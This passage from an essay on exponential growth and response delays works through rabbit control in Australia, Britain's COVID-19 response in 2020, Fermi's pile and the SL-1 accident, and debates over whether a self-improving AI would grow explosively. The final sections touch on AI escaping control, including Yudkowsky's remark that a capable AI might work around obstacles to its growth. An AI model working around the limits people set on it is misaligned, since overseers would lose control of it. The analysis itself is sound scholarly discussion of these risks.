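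Control today combines the viruses with poisoning and destroying warrens. The poison 1080 kills up to 90% of rabbits, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture, but at Barwon Park's growth rate the remaining tenth would replace the losses in about two years. PestSmart (2026) therefore advises landholders to follow the first "knockdown" with a "knockout" and a "mop-up", and to judge the work by how many rabbits remain per hectare, not how many they have killed. It also recommends acting when numbers are lowest and destroying warrens so that landholders don't have to repeat the knockdown every year. People have eradicated rabbits from several islands, but Williams and colleagues consider this rarely feasible on the mainland.

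### Why control failed

The growth was slow enough for people to follow. With k at 1.12 per year, the delay rule kτ < 1 allows a response to lag by almost eleven months. A parliament that has to pass a law and appoint inspectors needs longer than that, but a landowner who walks his fields can easily respond in time. Austin knew the rabbits were multiplying on his estate and was pleased about it. Western Australia, at the other end of the continent, had four decades' notice.

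Starting late did more damage. Hunters shot 14,253 rabbits at Barwon Park in 1866, a rough guide to how many a determined effort on one estate could remove in a year. Dividing that number by k, as in the earlier calculation of corrective power, gives the largest population such an effort could have held steady, about 12,700. If the rabbits grew from 24 at 1.12 per year, they passed that number in the northern summer or autumn of 1865. The 1866 hunting was therefore about a year too late to contain them, even if containment had been the aim and no rabbits had left the estate. A tenfold larger effort would have gained only two more years.

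Once the rabbits had spread, the main problem was that people couldn't kill a large enough share of them. They needed to remove about two-thirds every year, perhaps much more, across millions of square kilometres, and rabbits from the property next door could replace the ones a farmer killed. A few people cleared fenced land, so the task was possible on a small scale. The virus succeeded on a large scale because it multiplied along with its hosts, so no one had to pay for each additional rabbit it killed.

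Myxomatosis then gave landholders a second chance to act while rabbits were few. With numbers down by 95%, ripping up warrens and killing survivors was far cheaper than in 1949, and landholders had years before resistance to the virus became widespread. According to Williams and colleagues, few of them did this follow-up work. The success of the virus had raised hopes that another one would control the rabbits, and Williams and colleagues warned in their 1995 handbook that many landholders were still waiting for it.

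## COVID-19 in Britain in March 2020

In early March 2020, COVID-19 infections in Britain were tripling every five or six days, while the rabbits at Barwon Park had taken a year to triple. A landowner could watch a year's growth and still act in time, but the British government was working from figures that reflected infections that had occurred more than two weeks earlier.

### Estimates of the doubling time

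The government took its scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). On 18 March, SAGE still thought it reasonable to assume that cases doubled every five to seven days (*SAGE 17 minutes*, 2020). Two days later, *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020), by SPI-M-O, the committee of modellers that advised SAGE, gave a doubling time of three to five days for intensive-care cases. *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) gave a doubling time of three to four days on 23 March, when the prime minister announced the first lockdown.

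Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues produced one of the analyses behind this revision, reported in *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (2021). They told the modellers on 20 March 2020 that confirmed cases were doubling about every three days in Britain and similar countries. Across Europe, they found an average doubling time of just under three days, with national estimates from 2.2 to 4.3 days.

The longer estimates came mostly from the first weeks of the outbreak in Wuhan, when cases were few and reporting was patchy. Pellis and colleagues argue that these estimates dominated because they came from the best-known research groups and journals. There were also shorter estimates. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London and a member of SAGE, had told another advisory committee on 28 January that Chinese cases seemed to be doubling every three to four days. Ferguson (2023) explains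 in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* that the strain that dominated Europe's first wave grew faster than the Wuhan virus partly because it had a mutation that the Wuhan virus lacked.

British data could do little to correct the error, because until mid-March Britain tested mainly travellers and their contacts. The first detailed case list modellers received, on 6 March, covered 116 people, of whom only eight were neither travellers nor contacts of travellers. The modellers used the right equation with the wrong value of k. Exponential growth bias doesn't explain this mistake, since they worked with exponentials every day.

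SAGE's consensus estimate also lagged behind those of its own members. Ferguson told Peston on 17 March that the new baseline doubling time was 4.3 days (Peston, 2020, *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak?*), but the next day SAGE repeated its estimate of five to seven days.

Ferguson thinks a doubling time of three days is too short. Total reported cases rose from 319 on 9 March to 1,543 on 16 March, which implies a doubling time of 3.1 days, but the number of tests per day almost tripled between the first and second weeks of March, and more testing finds more cases even if infections are level. He estimates a doubling time of 3.7 to 4.2 days from hospital figures. Pellis and colleagues answer this kind of objection by noting that hospital and intensive-care numbers in Italy, which depend less on testing, doubled every two to three days. The doubling time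 in Britain was probably between three and four days, and on either side's estimate the epidemic was growing much faster than SAGE had assumed.

### Reproduction number and generation interval

Public discussion centred on the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. R is the gain per cycle, and the cycle time is the generation interval, T, the time between a person's infection and the infections they cause. The growth constant is therefore k = ln(R) / T.

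Suppose the generation interval is five days. If R is 2, then k is 0.69 / 5, or 0.139 per day, and cases double every five days. If R is 2.6, k is 0.191 and the doubling time is 3.6 days. In a report on 16 March 2020, Ferguson's team used these two values of R in a far more detailed simulation, which gave doubling times of 5 and 3.8 days. Ferguson later raised his estimate of R to between 2.8 and 3. With R at 3, the formula gives a doubling time of 3.2 days.

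To stop the growth, people have to prevent a fraction 1 − 1/R of infections. When R is 3, this is two-thirds, about the same as the share of rabbits that had to be removed at Barwon Park. Britain had only about five days for each round, though, compared with the colonists' year.

Two diseases with the same R can therefore spread at very different speeds. Pellis and colleagues give an example from COVID-19, in which one early study estimated R at 2.2 from a doubling time of 7.4 days, using a long generation interval from SARS, a related disease. An R of 2.2 is also consistent with a doubling time of 3.5 days if people pass the virus on sooner. By the simple formula, the two generation intervals are about 8 and 4 days. After a month, the slower epidemic has grown 17-fold and the faster one about 400-fold.

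The formula treats all generation intervals as equal. In reality they vary, and *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, a paper comparing the two measures, gives a version for intervals that follow a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve with shape a and rate b:

k = b(R^(1/a) − 1)

The mean interval is a/b. With a mean of five days, a shape of 4 and an R of 2.6, cases double every 3.2 days instead of 3.6. People infected early start their own chains of infection sooner, which speeds up growth more than the late infections slow it.

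Because R depends on such assumptions, it is hard to estimate even when the growth rate is known. For a growth rate of 0.25 per day, Pellis and colleagues obtained values of R from 2 to 5. They recommend deciding when to act based on the growth rate and the detection delay, which researchers can estimate from case records without a complicated model. R is still useful for working out how much transmission to prevent, but not how soon to act.

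### The response delay

Infected people developed symptoms after about five days on average, and those who became severely ill entered hospital in Britain about five days after that. From 13 March, people with symptoms were supposed to isolate at home and could get a test only if they needed hospital treatment, so most of the cases counted were infections at least ten days old.

The figures then had to reach the modellers. *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), from the meeting on 13 March, mentions a lag of five to seven days in the data. Ferguson describes a handful of exhausted officials at Public Health England, the agency that collected the figures, working more than 18 hours a day. If the lag was six days, the figures SAGE discussed on 13 March reflected infections from about 26 February.

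The government announced its first broad measures on 16 March, when it advised people to avoid social contact and asked whole households to isolate if one member had symptoms. That makes the response delay about 19 days. The lockdown followed a week later. The table shows how much an epidemic grows over these intervals at the doubling time SAGE assumed and at the two more realistic ones:

| Interval | Length | Doubling in 6 days | Doubling in 4 days | Doubling in 3 days |
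|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 7 days | 2.2-fold | 3.4-fold | 5.0-fold |
| Infection to hospital | 10 days | 3.2-fold | 5.7-fold | 10-fold |
| Infection to figures for modellers | 16 days | 6.3-fold | 16-fold | 40-fold |
| Infection to the measures of 16 March | 19 days | 9-fold | 27-fold | 81-fold |

Someone who knew the delay but assumed a six-day doubling time would have expected ninefold growth. The true growth was three to nine times that.

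With a doubling time of three days, the delay rule kτ < 1 allows a response to lag by only 4.3 days, which is shorter than the incubation period alone. Britain therefore could not have controlled the epidemic by gradually adjusting its measures as case numbers came in, and had to push R below 1 and keep it there.

It was also hard to see quickly whether a measure was working. Pellis and colleagues found that the effect typically took at least nine days to appear in the case numbers. After Britain told people with symptoms to isolate on 13 March, daily cases kept growing at 0.24 per day for another nine days and rose about eightfold. On 18 March SAGE expected to wait two to three weeks for reliable data on the measures, which was too late to help it decide whether to add more. At that growth rate, doubling the number of hospital beds would have delayed the point when they ran out by only about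 three days.

Poor data also hid how far the epidemic had progressed. On 11 March, the most detailed case list showed 16 hospital patients with no link to travel. By 21 March there were 2,156 COVID-19 patients in hospital. Ferguson points out that even with three-day doubling, 16 patients would have become only 160 by then, so the earlier list must have missed more than 90% of them. The epidemic was about two weeks further along than the list indicated.

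Modellers tried to get around this by estimating infections from deaths. If 1% of infected people die, each death represents about 100 infections, but those people fell ill roughly two weeks earlier. Ferguson and a colleague assumed that infections had grown tenfold since then, so each death implied about 1,000 current infections. With a three-day doubling time, infections grow 25-fold in two weeks, and each death implies 2,500. An error in k therefore distorted the estimate of current infections as well as the forecast.

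Some of the delay came from how the decision was made. Ferguson (2023), in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, says that no one formally compared the harms of overreacting and underreacting. He suspects that the enormous social and economic harm of suppressing the epidemic made SAGE inclined to wait for more certainty. When infections double every three or four days, they grow to about three to five times their number during a week spent waiting for evidence.

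Faster testing would have reduced the delay most directly. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates a government that adjusts its restrictions according to measured cases. Cutting the measurement delay from 14 days to two reduced total cases by 80% and the average level of restrictions by 6.7%.

### The cost of a week

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on government decisions on 20 November 2025. The inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarises the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". The inquiry concluded that starting the lockdown a week earlier, as it said should have happened, would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 by 1 July 2020. It also found that earlier restrictions might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary.

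The number comes from a model by Knock and colleagues in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They estimated that England had 48,600 deaths in the first wave and would have had 25,600 if the lockdown had started a week earlier. The inquiry subtracted the second figure from the first to get 23,000. The model's 95% range for the second figure is 15,900 to 38,400, so the earlier lockdown could have avoided about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths. In the model, starting the lockdown a week later would have raised the total to 132,800.

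The summary of the inquiry's report said that modelling had "established" the reduction of 23,000. Humpherson (2026), writing for the UK's statistics regulator in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, objected that the word overstated the certainty. He had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown a week earlier. The inquiry was therefore wrong to attribute the 23,000 to an earlier lockdown alone.

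The inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" had been too definitive. But he maintained that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence, and that the point about voluntary measures did not change it.

Other critics went further, with GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reporting that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson of Oxford accused the inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact. A commentator for UnHerd (2025) complained that the inquiry had ignored peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduce mortality. These objections are more about whether the government needed to make the restrictions compulsory than about the effect of delay. If contacts had fallen a week earlier for any reason, the epidemic's peak would have been smaller.

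It is less certain how much an earlier lockdown would have helped. A doubling time of three to four days implies that acting a week earlier would reduce infections by 70% to 80%, but in Knock and colleagues' model deaths fall by only about half. Ferguson attributes the modest reduction to a faster-growing autumn wave, but an autumn wave can't explain a figure that only counts deaths up to 1 July. A second model, in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, comes closer to the simple calculation, with 74% fewer confirmed cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. Both models in effect assume that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, when they knew of fewer deaths and may have felt less urgency.

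### How k turned negative

People lowered k by meeting fewer people, and they started before the law required it. On the weekend before the lockdown, the number of people passing through London's transport hubs was already down by 80% to 90%, according to *SAGE 18 minutes*. SAGE couldn't tell whether this was enough to bring R below 1.

Ferguson doubts we will ever know whether voluntary measures could have suppressed the epidemic in Britain. Sweden managed it with mostly voluntary measures, though it took longer than Britain or Denmark and reduced R by less. Brazil had no national lockdown and did not suppress its epidemic until the autumn of 2020. Immunity among people who had already caught the virus probably helped, but waiting for immunity means letting the epidemic approach its carrying capacity.

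In Britain's first lockdown, R fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. With a five-day generation interval, this put k between −0.10 and −0.07 perday, so infections halved every seven to ten days. A lockdown can change k almost immediately, because infected people cannot infect those they no longer meet, although they still infect members of their own household. The change takes longer to appear in the statistics. In Hubei, the Chinese province that includes Wuhan, reported cases peaked about two weeks after the lockdown.

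The decline was also much slower than the growth had been. At a three-day doubling time, infections grow fivefold in a week, and reversing that growth takes 16 to 23 days at the first lockdown's rates of decline. In the second model, a week's delay had an even larger effect. If England had acted a week earlier, it could have reached the case numbers of 1 June after 35 days of full lockdown instead of 69.

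## Nuclear chain reactions: Fermi's pile and the SL-1 accident

A person with COVID-19 took about five days to infect others, while most neutrons in a nuclear reactor produce the next generation in less than a thousandth of a second. Even so, Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, took two minutes to double its output, and Fermi shut it down when he chose. At the SL-1 reactor in Idaho in 1961, power doubled about every three thousandths of a second, and the accident killed all three operators. The gain per cycle in the two reactors differed by only 2–3%.

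### Fermi's pile

A uranium atom that absorbs a neutron can split, or fission, releasing energy and more neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape or are absorbed by other materials, and others split more uranium atoms. The gain per cycle, m, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. When m is 1, the reaction is "critical", meaning it just sustains itself.

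Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite bricks into a "pile" in a rackets court under a stand at the University of Chicago's stadium. According to the Nuclear Museum, when someone asked Fermi what he would do if anything went wrong, he replied, "I will walk away – leisurely." *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recounts that Fermi expected the pile to become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. The team therefore kept cadmium-covered rods in the pile to absorb neutrons while they added the 57th layer.

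On the afternoon of 2 December 1942, a physicist named George Weil pulled out the last rod in steps. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. A pile always contains a few stray neutrons, and each starts a chain of fissions. If m is below 1, every generation in a chain is smaller than the one before, and a single stray neutron leads to a total of

1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m)

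neutrons. At m = 0.99 the total is 100, and at 0.999 it is 1,000. The count therefore settles at a higher level after each step, and the levels show how close m is to 1. These measurements also allowed the team to stop building early. Fermi had planned a roughly spherical pile, but it reached critical size before the sphere was complete, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account of the bomb project.

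Atomic Archive's *Time Out for Lunch* describes the last steps. At 3:20 Weil moved the rod six inches and the count levelled off again. Five minutes later Fermi asked for another foot and told his colleague Arthur Compton that this time the trace "will not level off". (The accepted time is now 3:36, according to Atomic Archive.) The count doubled every two minutes until Fermi stopped the reaction 28 minutes later. If it kept that pace throughout, it grew about 16,000-fold.

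### Prompt and delayed neutrons

Yudkowsky puts m at 1.0006 for the final step. From k = ln(m) / T, a doubling time of two minutes then requires an average cycle time of about 0.1 seconds. Most neutrons take much less time than that. Over 99% are prompt neutrons, which an atom emits at the instant it splits. The other 0.6% are delayed neutrons, which the radioactive fragments emit as they decay. Half of the delayed neutrons appear within four seconds of fission, according to General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation* (1962), and the slowest take a minute or more.

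The delayed neutrons controlled the pace because the prompt neutrons could not sustain the reaction alone. The gain from prompt neutrons alone was 1.0006 × 0.994, or 0.9946, so a chain of prompt fissions died out after producing, on average, 1 / (1 − 0.9946), or about 185 neutrons. The fragments from those fissions later emitted 0.6% as many delayed neutrons, about 1.11, and each of these started a new chain.

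We can describe the pile's growth as a loop that gains 0.06% every tenth of a second, or as a loop that gains 11% over each wait for the delayed neutrons, which is about 18 seconds on these rounded figures. Both descriptions give the same doubling time, but the second shows that the operators were waiting for the delayed neutrons.

According to Yudkowsky, if all the neutrons had been prompt, the same m of 1.0006 would have doubled the count every tenth of a second. He doesn't show the calculation, but the figure implies a cycle time of about 0.0001 seconds. If neutrons in graphite actually took ten times as long, the count would have doubled about every second, still a hundred times faster than it did in the pile.

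Under the delay rule kτ < 1, Fermi's team had almost three minutes to respond. With a doubling time of a tenth of a second, they would have had 0.14 seconds, about half the time a person needs to see a stick tilt and move a hand. The growth that took 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds.

The delayed neutrons give operators this time only while m is between 1 and about 1.006. At the upper limit, the reactor is "prompt critical", meaning that prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction. Above it, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and the effective cycle time falls from about a tenth of a second to the lifetime of a prompt neutron.

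### SL-1

SL-1 was a prototype for small power plants that the US Army wanted to build in remote places. The operators had shut it down over Christmas, and on the night of 3 January 1961 a crew of three arrived to reconnect the control rods to the machinery that moved them. They had to lift each rod about three inches by hand, according to *Proving the Principle*, a history of the Idaho site. Investigators later found the central rod jammed 20 inches out.

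General Electric, which took the wrecked reactor apart for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), estimated that SL-1 became critical with this rod 16.7 inches out and prompt critical at 17.6 inches. A person could therefore have controlled the reactor only within a band less than an inch wide. In the company's simulations, the withdrawal that best fitted the evidence moved the rod from 16.7 to 20 inches in 125 milliseconds. At a steady speed, the rod would have crossed the controllable band in about 34 milliseconds.

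With the rod at 20 inches, the reactivity was about 2.4%, or an m of about 1.025. A neutron lived for about 0.00006 seconds. These figures imply that the power grew by a factor of e every 3.5 milliseconds. General Electric settled on four milliseconds, partly because the rod may not have been fully at 20 inches when the power peaked. It also checked this estimate against the damaged fuel and found that growth at three milliseconds should have vaporised more fuel than the evidence suggested, while growth at five was too slow to explain the damage.

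| Reaction | Gain per cycle | Cycle time | Growth constant | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi's pile | 1.0006 | 0.1 s on average | 0.0058 per second | 2 minutes |
| Fermi's pile if all neutrons were prompt | 1.0006 | 0.0001 s | 7 per second | 0.1 s |
| SL-1, prompt neutrons only | 1.015 | 0.00006 s | 250 per second | 0.0028 s |

The first two rows have the same gain per cycle, but the doubling times differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

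At SL-1 the power peaked at about 19,000 megawatts, more than 6,000 times the reactor's rated power, according to Atomic Insights' *Accident Consequences*. General Electric's simulations started from about 400 watts. Reaching the peak from there takes about 25 doublings, or 70 milliseconds, which is too fast for the crew to have responded. In the 0.3 seconds a person takes to react to a tilting stick, the power would have doubled over a hundred times if nothing had stopped it. General Electric noted that the man holding the rod could have reacted only to the realisation that he shouldn't have pulled it, not to the power surge itself.

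The reactor stopped itself when its water turned to steam. Water slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, so losing it lowered the gain. But the steam took about three milliseconds to form after the surface of the fuel was hot enough, and at this growth rate the power more than doubled in that time. When power grows exponentially, each doubling releases as much energy as all the growth before it, so the delay more than doubled the energy released. General Electric calculated that the inside of the fuel plates could melt before any steam formed.

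The surge released 130 megawatt-seconds, or 36 kilowatt-hours, which is a few days' electricity for a house. It turned water into steam so quickly that the seven feet of water above the core hit the lid at about 160 feet per second. The impact threw the whole reactor vessel nine feet into the air.

No one knows why the man pulled the rod so far. General Electric had people pull a replica, and even a "casual" pull covered the distance that mattered in 75 milliseconds, faster than the accident required. INL, the national laboratory at the site, says the rod had a history of sticking, and a stuck rod that suddenly came free could also have caused the accident. General Electric could not determine which explanation was right, though it ruled out explosives.

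The reactor's condition may have narrowed the margin for error. The core's neutron-absorbing boron strips had been deteriorating, which made the reactor more reactive than planned, according to Atomic Insights. But Nelson (1961) wrote in *Report on the SL-1 Incident* that the deterioration was not necessarily connected to the accident. In November 1960 the operators had added cadmium to compensate, so the central rod had to be withdrawn 16.7 inches, rather than 14.3, for the reactor to go critical. General Electric concluded that the accident could be explained without any further loss of boron.

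The safeguards had to be in place before anyone touched the rod, so training operators to react faster would not have helped. What is Nuclear's *The SL-1 disaster* lists two changes to reactor design: machinery that limits how fast a rod can come out, and cores in which no single rod can start a chain reaction. Immediately after the accident, the AEC also checked the shutdown procedures at the country's 47 licensed reactors.

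### The analogy with self-improving AI

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky used Fermi's pile to argue that a self-improving process can change character suddenly, even if it keeps repeating the same step. Adding one more brick to the pile, or withdrawing a control rod another foot, can raise m, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, from 0.9994 to 1.0006, which he called "one hell of a big difference". Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows until something stops it. An AI's self-improvement might change in the same way if each improvement led to slightly more than one further improvement.

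*Why AI may not foom* makes two objections. The first is that we can learn little from the pile about how quickly an AI would improve, because neutrons have very short generations and there is no reason to expect the same of AI research. This is right, because whether m is above or below 1 determines only the sign of k, and the size of k also depends on the cycle time. With an average cycle of a tenth of a second, an m of 1.0006 doubles the neutrons in two minutes. If each cycle took a year, doubling at the same m would take almost 1,200 years.

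Hanson had mentioned both quantities in his opening post of the debate (Hanson and Yudkowsky). He wrote that tools which help to improve one another may advance especially fast when the "aiding cycles are short and the aiding relations are strong", that is, when T is small and m is large. He added that such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

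The second objection is that thinking doesn't resemble a burst of insights that either dies out or multiplies. People who have no immediate insight keep working on a problem, and an AI could fall back on a slower, more exhaustive search. This is a fair criticism of the idea that progress stops when m is below 1, but the reaction in the pile didn't stop below 1 either. Stray neutrons kept starting new chains, and the neutron count settled at a steady level. Slow search or human researchers could likewise keep starting new chains of improvement.

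Software improvements also differ from neutrons because they remain, whereas a neutron disappears when it splits an atom. The number of neutrons therefore corresponds to the rate at which new improvements arrive, and the AI's ability is the sum of all of them. If m is below 1 and researchers keep contributing at a constant rate, ability still rises in a straight line. The objection therefore does not rule out runaway growth when m is above 1.

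Yudkowsky's 2013 report makes better use of the analogy, because it also includes the distinction between prompt and delayed neutrons. The report asks whether an AI that improves its own thinking gets enough in return to keep improving, and it sorts the answers into three scenarios:

- In the "intelligence fizzle", m is below 1. Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more work, so the return on an amount of work w is only log(w). In base 10, a million units of work return 6 units, and reinvesting those 6 raises the return to only 6.000003.
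- In the "intelligence combustion", m is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. AI gradually speeds up growth, with the economy eventually doubling every month to every year, which gives people some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but says that Hanson hasn't confirmed it.
- In the "intelligence explosion", m is far above 1 even for prompt improvements. The AI rewrites its own software or takes over more computers, and doesn't have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

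The last scenario partly answers the objection about timescale. New chips correspond to delayed neutrons, and an AI that can sustain its growth through software alone is no longer limited by how fast new chips arrive. The scenario also shows why past growth can be a poor guide. Yudkowsky points out that if Fermi had judged the pile only by its slow, steady doubling and kept adding bricks, the result could have been a disaster.

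AI is unlikely to have a threshold as sharp as the pile's, though. Suppose each improvement leads to another 0.9 improvements within a month through software, and 0.2 after two years through better chips. The rate of improvement then doubles every 2.7 years. If the software gain rises to 1.05, so that software can sustain growth alone, the doubling time falls to about nine months, and at 1.2 it is just under four months. The numbers are invented, but in this example growth speeds up gradually as the software gain passes 1. The pile's threshold was sharp because a delayed neutron took over 100,000 times as long as a prompt one, whereas the chip loop here takes only 24 times as long as the software loop.

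Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he does not mean the pile as an argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He adds that AI is harder to control because a capable AI might work around an obstacle to its growth, whereas uranium doesn't push a cadmium rod back out. He also stresses that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict which movement of the rod would start the reaction. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could make such a prediction about AI, so his report gives no value for m or for the cycle time of a self-improving AI.

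## The 2013 estimate of an AI that doubles its intelligence every 58 years

Yudkowsky gave no growth constant for a self-improving AI, but *Why AI may not foom* gives one. It estimates that an AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers together would take 58 years to double its intelligence. At that pace governments would have decades to respond. The author claimed little certainty for the number and compared such forecasts to Greek scholars' speculation about the industrial revolution. The estimate is still worth working through because the author tried to derive k for AI from the observable progress of human researchers.

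### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The estimate builds on an argument in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). Suppose people build an AI slightly more intelligent than themselves. Designing machines takes intelligence, so this AI can design a better machine than people can, and that machine can design a better one still. The sequence goes far beyond human intelligence only if the steps don't shrink too quickly. Chalmers therefore assumes that the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion to intelligence. He calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

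He also describes how it might fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Together, these gains would raise intelligence by only about 21%, however many generations followed. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers pointed out that his argument requires every gain to exceed a fixed minimum, so critics have to show that gains of that size would stop. With a steady 10% gain per generation, intelligence would grow a hundredfold in 49 generations.

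In the formula k = ln(m) / T, the thesis puts the gain m above 1 but leaves open T, the time each generation takes. At 10% per generation, intelligence doubles every 7.3 generations, which is about a week if each takes a day and about seven centuries if each takes a hundred years. Chalmers expects the later generations to be quick for a separate reason, that the AIs would run on much faster hardware than the human brain.

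### The calculation

The 2013 essay turns the thesis into a growth equation:

du/dt = s · u

Here u is the quality of the AI's software and s is the growth constant, k in the notation used so far. An AI with twice as much hardware should find improvements twice as fast, so the author splits s into the amount of hardware, h, and the ease of finding improvements, r. The AI's overall intelligence is u × h. The equation then becomes

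du/dt = r · (u · h)

so the speed of progress is the AI's intelligence multiplied by the ease of finding improvements.

No one knows r for an AI, but human researchers also use intelligence to improve AI. The author argued that an AI at parity, meaning one as capable as all of these researchers working together, would make progress at the same rate as they do. Human researchers have not caused an intelligence explosion, so an AI that only equals them should not cause one either.

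The estimate uses 2080 as the date of parity, which was the median guess for the singularity on LessWrong in 2011, and treats AI research as if it had started in 2000. At parity, the software therefore contains 80 years of research, so u is 80. The AI adds one research-year per year, so du/dt is 1. The growth constant is 1/80, or 0.0125 per year.

The doubling time should then be ln 2 × 80, which is 55 years, not 58. The essay rounds 1/80 up to 1.3%, but that would shorten the doubling time to about 53 years. The 58 may come from the rule of 72, which estimates doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate and gives 72 / 1.25 = 57.6. The error is too small to affect the argument.

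Growth at 1.25% a year is very slow. The blog post *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* gives the example of a bank account that grows by 1% a year and doubles in about 70 years. The essay's AI would grow only slightly faster than that account, and about a quarter as fast as Franklin expected his bequests to grow. Under the delay rule kτ < 1, people could take up to 80 years to respond.

The estimate's weak point is that the essay changes the meaning of u. It introduces u as the number of upgrades to the AI's code, then treats it as the quality of the software, and finally sets it to 80 because researchers have worked for 80 years. These are the same only if quality rises in proportion to the years worked since 2000. In that case, software in 2080 would be exactly twice as good as in 2040, and software in 2002 would have been twice as good as in 2001.

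### The choice of starting year

One reader objected that the year 2000 was arbitrary, since the ancient Greeks had already discovered mathematics and logic that AI depends on. If progress is linear, the reader wrote, the estimated growth rate depends entirely on the date chosen as zero. This is correct. The doubling time is always ln 2 times the number of years counted, and parity in 2080 gives:

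| Research counted from | Years counted | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle's logic, about 350 BC | about 2,430 | about 1,700 years |
| 1956, when AI became a named field | 124 | 86 years |
| 2000, as in the essay | 80 | 55 years |
| 2060 | 20 | 14 years |

The AI and its rate of work are the same in every row. The percentage growth differs because it depends on where the count of research-years starts, and that count has no natural zero. Temperature in Celsius has the same problem. A rise from 10°C to 20°C looks like a doubling, but on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, it is an increase of 3.5%. Changing only the size of the unit doesn't affect the percentage, so a bank balance grows by the same percentage in pence as in pounds.

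The date of parity has a similar effect. If parity came in 2040 instead of 2080, the doubling time would be 28 years, even if the AI were the same. The author suggested a calculation like this for Eurisko, Lenat's self-revising program, at the point where it improved itself as fast as he was improving it. If Lenat had worked on it for five years by then, the formula would give a doubling time of three and a half years, only because the project was young.

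Counting work instead of calendar years largely removes this problem. According to *The Singularity is not coming*, an essay that argues against an intelligence explosion, the world's population of scientists doubled roughly every 50 years from 1500 to 1900. If the number of AI researchers doubles every ten years until 2080, most of the work before parity is recent, and the early years add little to the total. The total work then doubles in ten years whether the count starts in 1956 or 2000, and in seven and a half years if it starts in 2060.

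A reader of the 2013 essay made a similar point about computing power. If it doubles every 18 months, an AI that needs 80 years to redesign itself from scratch will do about 60% of the work in the last two years.

This correction settles the starting year, but it still assumes that doubling the work put into an AI makes it twice as good at research.

### Research-years and software efficiency

Software efficiency, the amount a program can do with a given amount of computing, does have a natural zero. Suppose, for illustration, that human researchers triple it every year. By the parity argument, an AI equal to all of them combined would do the same. The growth constant would then be ln 3, or 1.10 per year, and the doubling time would be 7.6 months.

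This is almost ninety times faster than the essay's AI, and close to the growth of Thomas Austin's rabbits at Barwon Park, which doubled every 7.4 months. The longest workable response delay falls from 80 years to 11 months. Only the measure of the AI's progress has changed, and it still equals the world's researchers in 2080.

The two measures give different results because a year of research adds 1 to the count of research-years but multiplies efficiency by 3. To double the count from 80 to 160, researchers need another 80 years, in which efficiency would grow by a factor of 3^80, or about 10^38. In the essay's model, an AI would therefore need software 10^38 times as efficient to do research twice as fast, whereas it would need software only twice as efficient if efficiency were the measure.

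The second assumption is easier to believe, because an AI that becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of itself on the same computers. It may still be too generous, since twice as many researchers don't necessarily make twice as much progress. But even if efficiency triples only once every ten years, it doubles every 6.3 years. Under the essay's model, the software would then have to become about 6,600 times as efficient before the AI did research twice as fast, which is still hard to believe.

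Chess ratings raise the same problem. If a program gains 40 points a year, its rating grows linearly. But every 120 points roughly doubles its odds against a fixed opponent, so those odds grow exponentially, doubling about every three years. Chalmers anticipated this problem, noting that for any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails.

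His remedy is to use only measures that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence, or to replace intelligence with a specific ability such as programming. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later philosophical critique, likewise treats specifying which quantity grows as the first part of any singularity hypothesis.

For the question of how fast an AI could improve AI, the most useful quantity is the speed at which it does AI research. The author of *Why AI may not foom* agreed in the comments that this was what "intelligence" meant in the essay. What we then need to know is how much a year of work by the world's researchers would speed up an AI's research. If the gain is a fraction f, the growth constant at parity is ln(1 + f):

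| Gain in research speed from one research-year | Doubling time at parity | Longest response delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 100 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 17 months |
| 200% | 7.6 months | 11 months |

The essay's calculation corresponds to a gain of 1.25%. That number follows from the choice of 2000 and 2080, and nothing in the calculation is evidence for it.

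### Growth after parity

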